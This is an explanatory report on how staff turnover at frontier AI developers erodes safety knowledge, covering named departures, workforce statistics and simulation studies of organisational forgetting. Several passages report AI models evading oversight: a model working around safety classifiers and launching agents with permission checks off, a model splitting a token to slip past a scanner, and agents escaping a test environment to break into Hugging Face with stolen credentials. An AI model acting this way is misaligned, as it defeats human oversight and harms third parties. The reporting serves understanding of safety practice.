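# Staff Attrition and the Loss of Safety Knowledge in Frontier AI Developers

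## What an organisation knows and how staff turnover removes it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. They employ specialists to find out whether a new model is dangerous and to keep it from doing harm, and some developers have repeatedly lost the people who led that work. Nuclear power, chemical manufacturing and aviation are high-hazard industries, in which a single failure can kill many people. They have dealt with losing experienced staff for much longer than AI developers have, and much of the evidence on how such losses affect safety comes from them and from hospitals.

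In a hypothetical case, a developer tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Safety training has taught the model to refuse such questions, and the grading program marks refusals as wrong, so the score is low whether the model lacks the knowledge or only refuses to share it. One engineer worked this out a year ago and has since run the test on a version of the model without the refusal training. She never wrote this down, because nobody else ran the test. She leaves a month before a launch. Her successor follows the written instructions, tests the finished model and gets a score well below the threshold for adding stronger safeguards. Everyone has followed the procedure, and the company launches the model without those safeguards.

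The engineer is fictional, but real tests have the same flaw. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes several weapons tests as "prone to refusal-based underperformance". Anthropic took several of the scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards that cause refusals. That version still refused or did badly on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic documented the problem, so a successor could learn of it.

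### What safety teams do

OpenAI (2025) described three groups in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit. A preparedness team forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities. Safety and alignment researchers work to make models reliable and get them to follow human intent. Platform safety teams set the rules for users, watch how models behave in use, act on violations and pass what they learn to the other two groups.

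Capability tests measure what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. Developers compare the results with thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. One round of testing can therefore affect whether a model is deployed and which safeguards it needs. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity on the basis of further evaluations, the first time it had placed a model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards that followed.

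Alignment tests instead check whether a model is honest and stays within its instructions. They too can stop a launch. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The reasons given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, were that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more inclined to overstep its task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

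Safety staff also build safeguards such as classifiers, which are separate programs that read exchanges with a model and block the dangerous ones. They monitor models in use, including use by their own colleagues. By monitoring internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, launching helper agents with the permission checks switched off. Such behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, so somebody has to know what to look for. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also lists containing models in sealed-off computing environments during research and responding to incidents.

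Before a launch at OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The developer then publishes the model with a system card describing its tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. With this much written down, a reader may reasonably ask what knowledge a departing employee could still take away.

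### What the documents leave out

Part of what an organisation knows is the reasoning behind its numbers. On two long virology tasks in that card, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. On a multiple-choice virology test the threshold is 0.221, the average score of human experts, so a newcomer can see where it comes from. The 0.80 threshold is more of a judgement call. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of the two tasks, and successors who wanted to make the task harder or change the threshold would need to know why their predecessors chose 0.80.

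Interpreting scores can also require knowing how a test has changed. Anthropic had recently rebuilt the multiple-choice test to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while on the new version Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and it published both sets of scores. An analyst who had the figures but didn't know about the rebuild could easily mistake the reversal for a change in the models.

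Staff also need background knowledge to interpret alerts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows everything a model does over a long task and can pause it for the user to review. If the alarm was false, the user lets the work continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has been tuning it to interrupt less. The people who tune it learn which alerts they can ignore. A newcomer without that experience may dismiss a real warning, or pursue false ones until colleagues stop responding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 mentions a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to get round the safeguards, while the company works on reducing false alarms. Staff need to remember that this setting was meant to be temporary and what would justify changing it.

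People also remember which shortcuts failed. In one incident that OpenAI described, a scanner blocked a model because it had detected an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces as the program ran, so the scanner never detected it. Each step could look acceptable alone. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access to the model and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. Checking single actions is simpler, so a new manager looking for savings might suggest going back to it. Anyone who had dealt with the incident would know why those checks were not enough.

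An organisation's knowledge also includes whom to call with a question, such as where a safeguard does and does not run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a gap in the coverage of Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. The case gives an idea of how long such a gap can stay open, though it is not evidence about turnover.

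### Tacit knowledge and organisational memory

Some of this knowledge could be written down but nobody has done so, and some is hard to put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the second kind famous. He wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) that "There are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how. A medical student can get the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside. Polanyi thought such skills could be partly analysed. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, which may help in training, but the learner still has to discover how to combine them.

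This report uses "tacit knowledge" more loosely, to mean know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot fully write down. The invented engineer's discovery was tacit only in this loose sense, since two sentences in a file would have saved it. An expert's feel for whether a model's laboratory plan would work is much closer to what Polanyi meant. Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, on a written scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. They may have tried different things with it, but the scale alone did not make their ratings agree. Anthropic also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward. A new employee probably has to learn that kind of judgement by working beside someone who has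 it, a process the sociologist Harry Collins later studied in laboratories.

Organisational memory is the wider term. It covers whatever an organisation can still use of its past experience. The phrase is a metaphor, since a company has no mind to remember with and people have to maintain whatever it keeps. The standard reference is a 1991 article by the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson, which more than 300 articles had cited by the time of *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*, a study of how later writers used it. Their list of places where memory resides included individuals, culture, procedures, the structure of roles and the physical workplace. For an AI developer a slightly different list is handier:

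- People, who hold the tacit knowledge and also plenty of plain facts that never reached a file.
- Records, such as system cards, test logs and incident reports. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for making structured safety documentation a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward.
- Tools, including test code, marking programs and classifiers. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new tests, and those can go on catching the same failures after everyone who saw the originals has left.
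- Routines, such as the review before internal deployment that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers. Staff can follow a routine without knowing who designed it or why.
- Relationships: who knows what, and whose worry deserves an immediate answer. Psychologists call a group's shared sense of who knows what its transactive memory.

A departure empties the first store directly and damages the last. The other three survive on paper or in code, but lose value when nobody left knows that a record exists or can tell when a tool has stopped working properly.

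An organisation's knowledge also goes out of date when nobody leaves. Knowledge depreciation is the rate at which past experience stops improving present performance, and in AI it is probably high. Anthropic intends to drop one of its biological tests because it doubts that the results are a good guide to whether a design would work in practice, and between risk reports it updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. Some of what a departing employee knows would have been worthless within a year anyway, which is a reason not to count every departure as an equal loss.

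### Three ways turnover can harm safety

Turnover is the share of posts in a workforce, team or other group that change holders in a period, whether people quit, are dismissed or move elsewhere in the company. Attrition covers only departures from the organisation, whether or not anyone replaces the leavers. Suppose four members of a safety team of twenty resign in a year, two transfer to a product team, and the company fills all six posts. Turnover is 30% and attrition is 20%. Neither figure shows whether one of the six was the only person who understood a test. That depends on which posts are safety-critical roles, meaning posts whose vacancy or poor performance could let a serious hazard go unnoticed or uncontrolled.

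The most familiar harm is that departing employees take knowledge with them. In the invented case, the successor may have been just as able as the engineer but lacked one fact. The remedies are documentation and a good handover, which is the structured transfer of responsibility and current knowledge from one person or team to another. When knowledge is hard to write down, the departing employee and the successor need time working together. A company can also anticipate losses with a knowledge-loss risk assessment, which scores posts by how soon the holder may leave and how hard their knowledge is to replace.

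Turnover can also break up a team that worked well together, even if no knowledge leaves the company. This could happen if the engineer had only moved to another floor and left excellent notes. She and the colleague who ran the classifiers had worked together for three years, and he knew to stop what he was doing when she called a result "odd". Her replacement uses the word about everything, so he can't tell which results need his immediate attention. Notes do little to fix this, but moving people in groups might help, as might giving a new team time to practise before a real launch.

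A departure can also leave a post empty or filled by a novice. The company is then short of staff or general skill, and even a good handover file is no use if nobody has time to read it. The remedies are deputies, early hiring, training, minimum staffing levels and, if necessary, a later launch. High-hazard industries have a procedure that can reveal such problems in advance, called management of organisational change. Before changing staff, roles or reporting lines, a company formally assesses how the change would affect safety.

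A company that mistakes one of these problems for another may spend money on the wrong remedy, such as writing manuals for a team that needs two more people. Many studies cannot distinguish between them. When a hospital ward loses a third of its nurses, it loses knowledge, the remaining staff work with strangers, and some shifts are filled by novices or left unfilled, all in the same months. A study that compares the number of leavers with the number of accidents measures only the combined effect. Separating the effects requires data on vacancies, the replacements' experience and who had worked with whom, and few organisations keep all of that in usable form.

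### Cause or symptom, company or field

Even a strong correlation between turnover and accidents would not show that turnover causes accidents, because bad management can cause both. If executives overrule test results and exhaust their staff, people will leave and hazards will go uncorrected. A bonus for staying would then keep the staff without making anything safer. Danger can also cause turnover, when employees see it coming and resign over it. Such resignations are a sign of a problem at the company, regardless of any knowledge lost with them.

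More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A badly run company may drive out the people who could have limited the damage, so their departures result from bad management and then add to the damage. The most useful evidence comes from departures unrelated to working conditions, such as retirement at a fixed age, and from trials in which researchers change only staffing or handover. Timing also helps a little, because departures cannot have caused a hazard that existed before them.

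A departure can also affect one developer differently from the field as a whole. A researcher who moves from one developer to another takes along general skills, such as recognising when a model is holding back on a test, so the second company gains roughly what the first one lost. The field loses those skills only when people give up safety work altogether. Knowledge specific to one company, such as why a classifier has a particular setting, is of little use elsewhere, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid the researcher to mention it, so it can vanish from the first company without reaching the second. If a single careless launch by any one developer could do great harm, a gain at one company does not cancel a loss at another, and moves that look harmless for the field as a whole may still leave one developer dangerously short of safety expertise.

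Turnover can also have benefits, because newcomers bring methods from elsewhere and question habits that long-serving staff no longer notice. People who leave can take good safety practice to other developers, regulators or independent testers.

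## Departures from AI developers' safety teams

AI developers do not publish lists of who holds their safety roles. Outsiders learn about departures mostly from news reports, resignation letters and posts on the social network X, plus estimates that two firms have compiled from public career information. OpenAI gets most of the coverage, which makes its safety roles the easiest to trace but may also make the company look worse than others whose staff leave quietly.

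### Safety posts and teams at OpenAI

| Post or team | Led by | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | To 2024 |
| | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 |
| | Saachi Jain (interim) | From July 2026 |
| Head of preparedness | Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 |
| | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | 2024 to 2025 |
| | Dylan Scandinaro | From February 2026 |
| Superalignment team | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 |
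| AGI Readiness team | Miles Brundage | To October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment team | Josh Achiam | 2024 to February 2026 |

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, as Lawfare recounts. Ten months later the team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned within days of each other and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). He also wrote that his team had been struggling to get computing power. If so, the shortage began before anyone left, and keeping Sutskever and Leike would not have fixed it.

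*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports one of the few published counts of a safety workforce. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people had been working there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. By August 2024, about 16 remained. He described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. His count is one former employee's estimate of a loosely defined group. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record but did not address the count. Kokotajlo also said that some Superalignment staff had moved to other teams at OpenAI, where they could continue similar projects. Because these staff stayed at the company, their moves probably caused less loss of knowledge than the resignations did.

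OpenAI later disbanded two smaller teams. It closed the AGI Readiness group when Brundage resigned. In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that the company had also disbanded Mission Alignment, which had seven members according to Tech Brew (2026). Mission Alignment promoted the company's goal that AGI should benefit all of humanity, so closing it probably lost OpenAI less testing knowledge than closing a team that measures dangerous capabilities would have.

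OpenAI made a larger change in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving, and Jain would stand in while the company looked for a permanent successor. OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead for the second time in less than two years. Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had worked on alignment, on reward systems based on written rules, and on tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI lost about five years of experience when he left, although he had been head for only about two.

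A merger like this could help safety staff hear about problems earlier, because they would work alongside the model builders, but it could also leave them reporting to a manager who is also responsible for advancing the research. The best evidence so far is the decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Jain explained in public less than three months after taking over. It suggests that an interim head in a newly merged department can still help hold a model back. Outsiders cannot tell from the decision whether the testing was as thorough as it had been under Heidecke.

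Average tenures are hard to calculate. Among completed terms as head of safety systems, the news reports give both a start and an end only for Heidecke's, and for the start they give only the year. Two people served as head of preparedness between October 2023 and December 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman advertised the post, so their terms averaged at most 13 months. A head who needed six months to learn the tests would spend nearly half of a 13-month term doing so.

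### A resignation and three dismissals in autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of information for a task. The incident is background to both disputes below.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October. He had previously led transparency work on its safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic explaining his resignation, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He objected that this method guarantees some failures, and that the stakes of each failure rise as models become more capable. He cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He thought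 the company was rushing from one launch to the next and could not reach the level of care it needed, but he did not blame his colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working.

Robinson's alternative was for AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that this approach is meant to ensure one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. Robinson thought AI companies did not know how to work like this but that people in other industries did.

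An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of the reply concerned technical safeguards, while Robinson's main complaint was about pace. Neither side published details that would settle the matter, such as how many days testers had before a given launch or how often they asked for more time.

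Robinson's argument has a consequence for staff turnover, though that is not its main subject. In a company with proper redundancy, no safeguard would depend on what one employee remembers, so Robinson's own departure would matter little. If he is right that OpenAI lacks such redundancy, each departure from its safety team is riskier than a similar departure from a nuclear plant would be.

At about the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both the company's account and the different one the researchers gave in an open letter.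 Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

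OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. Whoever is right, successors have to rebuild working relationships like those Korbak had with an outside investigator and Balesni had with people at rival companies. The letter also warned that the company's messages about the firings had weakened a culture in which staff spoke freely about safety. If that is true, managers could hear less about hazards even from staff who stay.

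The dispute resembles one from earlier in the year. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to CNN, OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, and she called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

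### Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind

Two departures from Anthropic drew wide attention in 2026, though neither person was the company's head of safety. Mrinank Sharma, one of the two who left, led its Safeguards Research team until February. His resignation letter warned that "the world is in peril" but gave no specific reason for leaving. Anthropic told CNN that he had not been in charge of its broader safeguards.

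Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, rather than on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he said that neither was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). His exit took little knowledge from Anthropic's safety teams, so it is better evidence of what staff believe about the risks, particularly because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He stayed, so alarm about the risks does not by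 itself predict who will leave.

Two xAI co-founders left within 24 hours in February 2026, after which half of the company's founders remained. At least five other employees announced their departures that week. Elon Musk said that a reorganisation to speed up growth had "required parting ways with some people". CNN did not identify any of those leaving as safety staff. The departures came after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced nonconsensual sexual images of women and children for weeks, so they cannot have caused that failure.

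Google DeepMind has lost more famous scientists than the other companies, and the reports do not describe them as safety staff either. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) lists that summer's departures. Noam Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. In August chief scientist Jeff Dean left with three colleagues to start a company, and on the same afternoon Demis Hassabis handed daily control of DeepMind to its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu. The change in daily control may matter most for safety, because whoever runs a developer day to day has a large say in whether to delay a model, and a new chief has to learn whose warnings to take seriously.

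### Reasons for leaving

People who left safety work and explained why in public most often cited disagreement over safety, as Leike, Kokotajlo and Robinson did. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in February 2026, objected to its advertising plans and warned that ChatGPT could manipulate users who had confided in it. These statements are not a fair sample of departures, because people who leave for a larger share grant are less likely to explain themselves publicly than people who resign in protest.

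Leaving can also cost people money, which makes their stated reasons more believable. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon resigned two months before his stock options would have vested. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though it does not show that he was right about the danger.

Money is the more common explanation for moves between companies. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft and the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they go public. They also mentioned low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Employers also use money to keep staff. According to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, with extra equity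 of $20 million or more, to stop staff from joining a start-up founded by Sutskever. DeepMind reportedly has agreements with some researchers that bar them from joining a rival for six to twelve months after they leave, while it continues to pay them. During that period, neither DeepMind nor a rival has their daily help.

Limits on publishing have also driven some people away, though the evidence is thinner. DeepMind introduced stricter internal review in 2025 and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. The Financial Times reported that this made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products, which includes much safety research. Tom Hurd, the founder of the data firm Zeki, noted that DeepMind's recruitment and retention worsened over the same period. Competition for staff also intensified, among other changes, so the timing alone doesn't show that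 the publishing limits were the cause. At OpenAI, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about AGI risk.

Departing staff rarely cite exhaustion publicly. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up she co-founded after leaving OpenAI, because the role was damaging her health. Burnout may well be more common than this single case suggests, since people have little reason to tell future employers about it.

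The remaining group did not choose to leave. A retention bonus would not have kept Beiermeister or the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. Their teams needed time for a handover, which a sudden dismissal usually rules out.

### What the workforce figures measure

Two sets of figures allow a rough comparison between companies. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to calculate the share of each company's hires who were still there two years later. Zeki, a British data company whose results Nolan published in August 2026, compared arrivals with departures among 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies.

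| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | Not reported |

If people left at a steady rate, SignalFire's percentages would mean that Anthropic lost about 11% of such staff a year, DeepMind 12%, OpenAI 18% and Meta 20%. The Meta figure covers the whole company, because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately. SignalFire examined 2023 and 2024 and left out xAI, which did not exist for all of that period. The figures cover every kind of employee, including sales staff and recruiters, and they depend on people keeping their profiles up to date.

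Nolan's 2025 article described the 80% as the retention rate for people Anthropic had hired "over the last two years". That would include someone who had started the previous month and had hardly had time to leave. SignalFire itself measures retention over two years from each person's start date, so a burst of recent hiring does not inflate its figure.

Zeki's ratio depends on hiring as well as departures. Suppose two companies each have 100 researchers and lose ten in a year. If one hires 20 people and the other hires 220, their ratios are 2 and 22, although both have lost the same share of their staff. The fall in DeepMind's ratio from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the summer of 2026 could have come from more departures, slower hiring or both.

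A similar problem affects Zeki's finding that DeepMind has had a net loss of specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text. These specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left over twelve months and 15.6% of those who joined. But DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one it lost. At that rate, 100 leavers would include 19 such specialists and 200 joiners would include 31, so the number of specialists may have risen while their share of the staff fell.

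Zeki also found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left DeepMind. The paper came out in 2021, so they left at a rate of about 11% a year, roughly the ordinary rate that SignalFire's figures imply for the company. Normal attrition can therefore remove almost half of an expert team in five years. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had also reassigned most of the original authors during the previous year, which dispersed the team further.

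### Why fast hiring lowers average tenure

In a fast-growing company, average tenure mostly reflects hiring rather than how much experience the company has kept. For example, a team of 100 people might have an average tenure of three years, then hire another 100 at an even pace over the next year and lose nobody. At the end of that year, the original members would average four years and the newcomers six months, so the team's average would have fallen from 3 years to 2.25.

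If headcount grows steadily at a continuous rate g and people leave at a constant rate d, average tenure settles at 1/(g + d) years, because each older group of recruits was smaller to begin with and has since lost more of its members. Zeki's figure for the growth in Anthropic's researchers and engineers, 152% a year, corresponds to g = 0.92. At that rate, average tenure would settle at about 13 months even if nobody ever left. If roughly one person in ten left each year (d = 0.1), it would settle at about 12 months. With DeepMind's growth of 27%, the same departures would cut average tenure from 4.2 years to just under 3. A short average tenure at Anthropic is therefore almost no evidence of whether people are leaving.

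Fast growth can leave a developer short of experienced staff even if nobody resigns, and that shortage can point to a safety problem. After a year of 152% growth with no departures, about 60% of staff have been there for less than twelve months. At OpenAI's growth rate, the share is 49%. Newcomers depend on longer-serving colleagues for the history of older tests, and each of those colleagues has more newcomers to teach.

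### Where the leavers go

Many of the people in these reports kept working on AI, and some took their safety expertise to a rival. Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led alignment work there, followed that August but left within months for Thinking Machines. Scandinaro moved in the other direction, leaving Anthropic for OpenAI's preparedness post. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and in Zeki's data a quarter of the people who left DeepMind over twelve months went to Anthropic. If safety staff move in similar proportions, a good part of the expertise that OpenAI and DeepMind lose stays in the field and ends up at Anthropic.

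Some people also return. The Information reported in July 2026 that Weng was rejoining OpenAI, less than two years after leaving. She was returning to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to improve their successors, rather than to run safety systems. OpenAI may regain some of what she remembers about its early safeguards if the people now in charge of them consult her.

Growth is another reason to be cautious about the headlines. A company that loses five safety researchers and hires fifteen has more people for the work, and may be safer overall if the new hires are good and are trained. But the growth figures cover research and engineering as a whole. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. In groups that small, losing two or three people matters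 far more than a company-wide attrition rate suggests.

No public dataset separates safety staff from other employees. SignalFire counted everyone, and Zeki left out managers and executives, so Zeki's figures would probably miss the heads of safety teams. Kokotajlo's count, which fell from 30 to 16, does cover safety staff, but only one group in one bad year. It implies a far higher rate of loss than the 18% a year that SignalFire's figure implies for OpenAI as a whole.

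No public dataset links departures to incidents. In July 2026, it became public that OpenAI's head of safety systems was leaving and that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The news reports do not connect the two events. To test for a connection, an investigator would need to know who designed and monitored the testing environment, when any of them left, and what they told their successors.

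## Models, experiments and production records on organisational forgetting

No outsider has the records to trace what an AI developer forgets when a safety specialist leaves, but researchers have studied organisational forgetting in computer simulations, in laboratory groups whose members they can replace, and in factories that logged the labour spent on every ship or aircraft. An organisation can forget even if no individual does, because the people who remember may have left.

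### March's simulation of turnover

The best-known simulation suggests that some turnover can be good for an organisation. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, modelled 50 people who hold beliefs about a world with 30 features. The program sets each feature at random to 1 or −1. Each person believes 1, −1 or 0 about it, where 0 means no opinion. The organisation also has a "code", a list of official beliefs that stands for its rules, procedures and norms, and the code starts with no opinions. Every period then has these steps:

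1. People learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a person's own, that person adopts it with probability p1, the socialisation rate.
2. The code changes to match the best-informed people, meaning those who are right about more features than the code is. If most of them disagree with the code about a feature, it may switch to their view. The chance that it stays the same is (1 − p2)^k, where p2 is the code's learning rate and k is the number of these people who disagree with the code minus the number who agree.
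3. In the version with turnover, each person leaves with probability p3, and a newcomer with random beliefs takes the place.

Suppose p2 is 0.5 and ten people are better informed than the code. Seven of them disagree with it about some feature and three agree, so k is 4. The chance that the code keeps its old belief is 0.5^4, or about 6%.

Nobody in the model observes the world directly. Knowledge improves only because the code is updated to match the beliefs of people who happen to be right, and everyone else then learns from it. This process also makes people more alike, and once they all agree, learning stops and any shared errors remain. March ran each version 80 times and found that fast socialisation usually left the organisation with less knowledge in the end, because people gave up correct minority beliefs before the code could pick them up.

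Turnover always lowered people's average knowledge, since newcomers started out knowing nothing useful on average. Its effect on the code depended on the socialisation rate. When people adopted the code slowly, turnover made it less accurate. When they adopted it quickly, moderate turnover made the code more accurate, but heavy turnover harmed it. Moderate turnover helped because newcomers, though they knew less than the people they replaced, disagreed with the code more often and were occasionally right.

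March then let the world change, giving each feature a 2% chance of flipping in each period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to chance level, because everyone agreed and no one held the newly true beliefs. Replacing about 10% of the people in each period kept the code moderately accurate for as long as the simulation ran. AI changes quickly, so this part of the argument probably applies more to AI developers than to most companies. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* later extended the model with more realistic features and also found low levels of turnover beneficial.

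A real company cannot use the 10% as a target, because a period in the model does not correspond to any number of months. A bigger problem is that March's long-serving employees can leave with little loss of knowledge, because the code already contains most of what they know. The invented engineer who understood why a weapons test gave misleadingly low scores is the opposite case, because her discovery was not written down. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, allowed people to learn directly from one another and gave knowledge a tacit part that no code can transmit. They concluded that March's findings needed qualifying. March's case for turnover is therefore much weaker for a company that relies on what a few people remember than for one that writes things down well.

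In the simulation, an organisation could also gain new ideas without losing anyone. The code became most accurate when it changed quickly in response to people who were slow to adopt it. For a given average socialisation rate, a mixture of fast and slow adopters did better than a uniform group. In a safety team, this might mean that managers act quickly on objections and don't press recruits to agree with the official view in their first month. However, slow adopters supply most of the new knowledge while fast adopters get most of the benefit, so an individual has little reason to adopt the code slowly.

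March's paper also contains a model of competition, in which each company's performance varies around an average. Against one rival, only the average matters for winning. As the number of rivals grows, variability matters more, because finishing first among many takes an exceptional result. March expected recruits with untypical skills to raise both the average and the variability. But greater variability is a disadvantage for a company trying to avoid the worst result. An AI developer could therefore gain commercially from regularly hiring unconventional people while its safety work, where the worst result matters most, becomes less reliable.

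### Teams and hierarchies

Kathleen Carley's *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* (1992) uses simulation to compare teams with hierarchies, whereas March's model has no managers. Each simulated organisation faces a long series of similar but not identical problems. No member has all the information needed to solve one, and each decides from personal experience. Teams learned faster and reached a higher level of performance than hierarchies, but high turnover hurt hierarchies less, especially on tasks that could not be split into separate parts.

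One plausible reason is that a hierarchy stores experience at more than one level. When an analyst leaves, the manager above still knows which kinds of advice turned out well, but this helps only if the manager stays. At OpenAI, two people served as head of preparedness in little more than two years, so there was also turnover at the level that should have retained experience when junior staff left.

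A simulation can show that an effect follows from its assumptions, but researchers have to study real people to find out whether people behave that way.

### Laboratory groups with and without replacements

Linda Argote, an organisational psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues published an experiment in 1995 in which small groups made origami products over six periods. In half of the groups, the experimenters replaced one member after each period, while the other groups kept the same members. Both kinds of group produced more with practice, but the stable groups improved more, and their lead grew over time. Bad management can cause both departures and poor results in a company, but it could not have done so here because the experimenters decided who left.

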